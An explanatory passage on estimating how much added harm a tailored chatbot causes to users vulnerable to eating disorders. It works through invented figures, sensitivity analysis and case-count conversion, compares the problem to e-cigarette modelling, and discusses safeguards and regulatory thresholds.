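To judge whether chatbots make a population more ill, researchers have to combine three kinds of evidence. A trial can estimate how a chatbot changes symptoms, logs can show how many people use it in place of a forum, and surveys can show how many use it at all.

### Adding up the effects on 1,000 users

This example divides 1,000 vulnerable users of a tailored chatbot into the five groups in the formula for added harm. All the figures are invented. Each change in symptoms is measured in standard deviations, compared with what would have happened without the chatbot, and a positive number means worse symptoms.

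| Group | People | Change per person | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use the chatbot in place of community content | 300 | −0.05 | −15 |
| Use both | 200 | +0.15 | +30 |
| New to such content | 100 | +0.40 | +40 |
| Drawn towards help | 50 | −0.30 | −15 |
| Unaffected | 350 | 0 | 0 |
| Everyone | 1,000 | | +40 |

The average change is 40 ÷ 1,000, or +0.04 standard deviations.

The chatbot is slightly milder than the forum for the 300 people who switched. Someone who studied only those people would conclude that chatbots reduce harm. But the total would be zero if the 100 newcomers were unaffected, so the chatbot adds harm here only because it reaches people who would never have seen pro-eating-disorder content otherwise.

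Public health researchers have had a similar dispute about e-cigarettes, which may help smokers quit but may also lead young people to start smoking. In *Quantifying population-level health benefits and harms of e-cigarette use*, Soneji, Sung and colleagues (2018) modelled the effects of e-cigarette use in the United States in 2014. They estimated that about 2,000 more adults would quit smoking for at least seven years, while 168,000 more young people would become daily smokers. They calculated a net loss of 1.5 million years of life, even though they assumed that e-cigarettes were 95% less harmful than cigarettes. Assuming 50% instead barely changed the total, because most of the loss came from young people moving on to cigarettes. A mild chatbot could do harm in the same way if it led newcomers to a pro-ana forum.

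Other models give the opposite result. Lee, Fry and colleagues (2021), in *Estimating the reduction in US mortality if cigarettes were largely replaced*, cite estimates that e-cigarettes could prevent between 1.6 and 6.6 million US deaths by 2100 if they replace a large share of cigarettes. *Estimating the Population Health Impact of Recently Introduced Modified Risk Tobacco Products* criticises the model by Soneji and colleagues for assuming that only smokers who had recently tried to quit would switch. Much of the disagreement is therefore about who switches and who starts, and assumptions about these two groups could also reverse the result for chatbots.

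### How AI risk models get from a baseline to a marginal estimate

AI safety researchers have begun to do this kind of calculation for cyberattacks. In *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) choose specific scenarios and break each one into the number of attempts, the chance that an attempt succeeds and the damage if it does. They estimate these quantities first for a world with little or no AI, using historical records and case studies.

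Next they choose an indicator of what an AI system can do, usually its score on a standard test. They ask experts how each quantity would change if criminals had a system with a given score. The experts make their estimates alone, discuss them as a group and revise them. For each quantity they give a best guess, a lowest and highest plausible value, and their confidence that the truth lies between those two values. A computer combines the answers into a risk estimate, and the difference between that estimate and the baseline is the marginal risk.

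For eating disorders, the indicator could be the share of high-risk replies in an audit. Clinicians might estimate how much three months of use would change the symptoms of someone like Nora if that share were 1%, 10% or 30%. Murray and colleagues exclude tests scored by another AI system, because a change to the scoring system would invalidate earlier results. By that rule, clinicians would have to regrade the replies in *Safer for Whom?* before anyone used them in a model, because Claude scored them.

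The method has been tested in depth only on cyberattacks. Murray and colleagues think it would also suit harmful manipulation, but they don't claim it would suit diffuse harms that build up through a chain of effects over time. An eating disorder that worsens over months of conversation partly resembles both kinds of harm. The method is still a good way to get experts to state their guesses openly, though those guesses aren't evidence.

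### Which inputs have data

*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) divides the data for AI risk models into experiments, historical records and expert judgement. The calculation for eating disorders needs all three, and relies most on expert judgement for the inputs that most affect the result.

The best data are on reach, but the estimates vary widely. *General-purpose AI as a source of mental health support amongst 24,000 adolescents* (Okechukwu, Bear and colleagues, 2026) found that 2.7% of pupils surveyed in England had used AI for mental health support in the past year. The US survey by McBain's team found that 19.2% of young people had ever asked a chatbot for such advice. The English survey took place months earlier and listed AI as one of many sources of support, which may have lowered its figure. Both surveys probably missed many conversations about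 dieting. *AI Chatbot Use and Disclosure for Mental Health* cites a Pew Research Center finding that 64% of US teenagers have used a chatbot for any purpose.

Data on substitution are much weaker. Of the pupils who had used AI for support, 92.1% had also used another source that year, and Okechukwu and colleagues conclude that AI supplements other support. But a pupil who switched from friends to a chatbot in March would also count as using both. The survey also did not ask whether the chatbot had replaced pro-eating-disorder content, and few pupils would describe such content as support.

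*Support-Seeking After Market Withdrawal of a Purpose-Built AI Well-Being Tool (Ash)* (Stamatis, Kruzan and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence on what people do when they lose a chatbot. It surveyed former users of a wellbeing app that its developer had withdrawn from the United Kingdom. About 27% of respondents now relied mainly on general-purpose AI, 26% had no support, and 5% relied mainly on the National Health Service. Only 5.3% of the people invited responded, and most of the research team worked for the developer.

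The effects per person are mostly guesses. No trial has measured how symptoms change in people who switch from a pro-ana forum to a chatbot, or who use both. For newcomers, the nearest evidence is the pooled figure of 0.41 for websites and body dissatisfaction, which is close to the invented +0.40 but is weak evidence about symptoms months later. For people drawn towards help, the nearest evidence comes from trials of Therabot and the original Tessa, both specialised chatbots.

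Experts could supply the missing figures, but well-known cases may sway them. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) warns that experts may overestimate the likelihood of a recent, highly publicised failure, as a clinician who has just read about Tessa might here. The baseline also deserves at least as much checking as the effect of AI, because an error in it would carry through to the marginal estimate. In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025), nine people estimated the effect of AI, but only one reviewed each baseline.

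Murray and colleagues tested one reviewer by secretly altering three of the 12 probabilities he had to check, and he objected to all three. Researchers could test clinicians the same way. They could also ask clinicians to predict the result of a trial before it ends, which would show how much to trust their estimates where no trial exists.

### Testing the assumptions

The single figure of +0.04 is misleading on its own because it rests on so many guesses. The sensitivity analysis in the table shows how the result changes when one input at a time varies over an invented range and the others stay fixed.

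| Input | Range tried | Average change for all 1,000 users |
|---|---|---|
| Effect on people who substitute | −0.20 to +0.10 | −0.005 to +0.085 |
| Effect on people who use both | 0 to +0.30 | +0.010 to +0.070 |
| Effect on newcomers | 0 to +0.80 | 0 to +0.080 |
| Number of newcomers, with the rest unaffected | 20 to 200 | +0.008 to +0.080 |
| Effect on people drawn towards help | −0.60 to 0 | +0.025 to +0.055 |

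The effect on people who substitute the chatbot for the forum matters most because they are the largest group with any effect, even though that effect looked almost negligible in the first table. The chatbot would have to leave them about 0.18 standard deviations better off than the forum did to cancel out the harm to everyone else. A research team that can run only one more trial should probably study this group.

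Changing one input at a time can't show what happens if several guesses are wrong together. Researchers test that with a Monte Carlo simulation, in which a computer draws every input at random from its plausible range, calculates the result and repeats this thousands of times. Soneji and colleagues ran 100,000 repetitions.

If each of the four effects has a standard error of 0.10 and the errors are unrelated, about 95% of the results would lie between −0.03 and +0.11, and about 86% would be above zero. The chatbot would probably be adding harm, but a small benefit would remain possible.

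However, the errors may well be related. If people understate their symptoms more when they use a chatbot, all four estimates will be too low. Jackson and colleagues point out that most current risk models assume independent inputs, and that this assumption is rarely justified. If all four errors moved together in the example, the range would widen to between −0.09 and +0.17, and the share of results above zero would fall to about 73%.

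### From an average to a number of cases

Few people outside research know whether 0.04 standard deviations is a lot. A number of additional cases is easier to understand, and Furukawa and Leucht (2011), in *How to Obtain NNT from Cohen's d*, tested a way to calculate it. The method assumes that symptoms follow a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve, and that everybody's score shifts by the same amount:

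extra share of cases = Φ(z + d) − baseline share

Here d is the shift in standard deviations, Φ(x) is the share of a normal distribution below x, and z is the value for which Φ(z) equals the baseline share. If 5% of users start above the clinical threshold, z is −1.645. A shift of 0.04 raises that share to Φ(−1.605), or 5.43%. The chatbot therefore adds about 4 cases per 1,000 users, or one for every 235.

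The number of new cases depends as much on the baseline share of users above the threshold as on the size of the shift. If that share were 20%, the same shift would add about 11 cases per 1,000. Researchers who use a general-population baseline will therefore usually underestimate new cases among vulnerable users.

Furukawa and Leucht checked the method against data on 4,278 patients in ten trials of drugs for schizophrenia. Its predictions fell within the 95% confidence interval of the observed result in 35 of 36 comparisons. But the intervals were very wide where few patients passed the threshold, as is the case here, so those comparisons were a weak test of the method.

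The number of cases the chatbot adds nationally then depends on what share of vulnerable young people use it. In a country with 500,000 vulnerable young people (an invented figure), it would add about 60 cases if 2.7% of them used it and about 410 if 19.2% did.

### When a few people suffer most of the harm

The assumption that everyone shifts together has some support. In *The population mean predicts the number of deviant individuals* (1990), Rose and Day compared 52 populations in 32 countries. More people had high blood pressure in populations where the average was higher, with a correlation of 0.85, and the corresponding correlation for alcohol was 0.97. They concluded that whole distributions tend to shift together.

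But Rose and Day compared entire populations, whose members share much of their diet and customs. A chatbot affects only its users, and probably not all in the same way. *Diverse platforms, diverse effects*, a 100-day study of adolescents, found that social media had a small negative effect on wellbeing on average, but the effect was negative for 64% of the adolescents, absent for 24% and positive for 11%. A review, *Connected but at Risk*, reports that social media is more likely to harm adolescents who already have more symptoms.

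Among the 1,000 users, if 5% of each group start above the threshold and each group shifts by its own amount, the chatbot adds about 6.5 cases instead of 4. If the newcomers are unaffected, the average change is zero, but the chatbot still adds about 0.8 of a case. Because the bell curve is thinner further out, a shift towards illness moves more people over the threshold than an equal shift the other way moves back.

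Suppose instead that 40 users get worse by a full standard deviation and the other 960 do not change. The average change is again +0.04. If 5% of the 40 were above the threshold at the start, there would be about 8 new cases. If all 40 were already above it, there would be no new cases, but 40 people who were already ill would be much worse.

Counting cases also misses harm below the threshold. *Mental disorder and the strategies of prevention* describes survey data in which up to three-quarters of depression-related social disability occurred in people whose scores were too low to count as cases. Researchers should therefore report the average change, the number of new cases and the number of people who became much worse.

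They can also model vulnerable people separately. *Population-level effectiveness of alternative approaches to preventing mental disorders* uses a model that divides young people into those who are not vulnerable, those who are vulnerable, those with mild symptoms and those with a full disorder. In such a model, a chatbot could speed up the move from mild symptoms to a disorder without affecting people who have no symptoms.

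### What each pattern of evidence permits

Studies of added harm will rarely all agree, and each kind supports a different conclusion.

| Evidence | Conclusion it permits | Developer | Regulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot replies are worse than forum posts; nobody has measured the effect on users | The text is more dangerous, but its effect is unknown | Correct the failing replies | Require testing and correction |
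| Users feel worse after a short trial | The chatbot causes brief harm in people like the participants | Reduce the exposure and follow users for longer | Require precautions and follow-up |
| Tailoring makes users worse, but the tailored chatbot adds no harm to that of community content | The chatbot is more harmful than it needs to be | Restrict the tailoring responsible | Require safer default settings |
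| The chatbot adds harm by reaching new people | The population is worse off, even if the chatbot is milder than a forum | Stop introducing such content to people who did not seek it | Set stricter duties for products with more users |
| The difference is within the equivalence margin | Any average added harm is small, for the version and people tested | Check vulnerable groups and retest after updates | Accept the result for that version only |
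| Studies are small, biased or contradictory | Neither harm nor safety | Use cheap, reversible safeguards and collect data | Require access to data and better studies |

There can be a tailoring effect without added harm. Suppose that, compared with the forum alone, an untailored chatbot would lower symptoms by 0.10 standard deviations, while the tailored version leaves them unchanged. The added harm is zero, but the tailoring has cancelled a benefit that switching it off would restore.

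A finding of equivalence depends heavily on the margin. Under the assumptions above, a uniform shift of even 0.15 standard deviations would add 17 cases per 1,000 users. To limit the increase to one case per 1,000, the margin would have to be about 0.01. A trial would then need roughly 170,000 people in each group, compared with 762 for a margin of 0.15. Most research teams could not run a trial that large, so researchers who claim equivalence should report how many extra cases their margin would still allow.

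### Safeguards for everyone or only for people at risk

A developer who decides to act can protect all users or only those who seem vulnerable. In *Algorithmic hyperindividualisation and the transformation of vulnerability in substance use prevention*, Dockweiler, Westfeld and Schulenkorf (2026) trace this choice to the epidemiologist Geoffrey Rose, who distinguished a population strategy from a high-risk one. They note that the high-risk strategy is intuitively attractive because it focuses on the people most likely to benefit.

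A safeguard that protects only users who disclose an eating disorder can work badly here, because many newcomers have no diagnosis to disclose and some have no symptoms yet. Suppose it removes all the harm to users who disclose, and that these include 100 of the 200 people who use both sources but only 10 of the 100 newcomers. The average change would fall from +0.04 to +0.021. A weaker safeguard that halved the harm to everyone in both groups would reduce it to +0.005.

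The general safeguard also makes the chatbot more cautious with people who ask harmless questions about food. If the chatbot refused too often, it might fail to reach some of the 50 people it would otherwise have directed to help. A developer can combine a moderate safeguard for everyone with a stronger one for users who show signs of illness.

### When action need not wait for proof

A developer can correct a harmful reply without knowing whether a forum would have been worse. But deciding whether to remove the chatbot altogether requires an estimate of added harm that accounts for where users would go next. The survey by Stamatis and colleagues suggests that many would go to another chatbot.

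Even then, a regulator does not need certainty. Suppose a restriction would prevent 6 cases per 1,000 users if the chatbot is harmful, and cause 1 case per 1,000 if it is not, because some people would lose a route to help. If p is the probability that the chatbot is harmful, the restriction does more good than harm when

6p > 1 × (1 − p)

This is true whenever p is above one in seven, or about 14%. Waiting for a statistically significant trial would mean demanding far stronger evidence than the decision requires. If the restriction would cause as many cases as it might prevent, p would have to be above 50%. Restrictions that are easy to reverse need less evidence, because a regulator can lift them if a later trial finds no harm.

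The risk of severe harm to a few people is another reason to act early. A developer that finds such cases in its logs should respond to them without waiting for the average to change.

A regulator who limits added harm has to state the limit as a number. Jackson and colleagues criticise AI safety policies that refer to "meaningful uplift" without defining it in a way anyone could enforce consistently. By contrast, US aviation rules require failures that would prevent a safe flight and landing to occur less than once per billion flight hours, according to Murray and colleagues. A limit for chatbots might be one additional case per 1,000 vulnerable users per year, measured with a named questionnaire. No current study could show whether a product met that limit, so the regulator would also have to require companies to give independent researchers the usage data needed to check.
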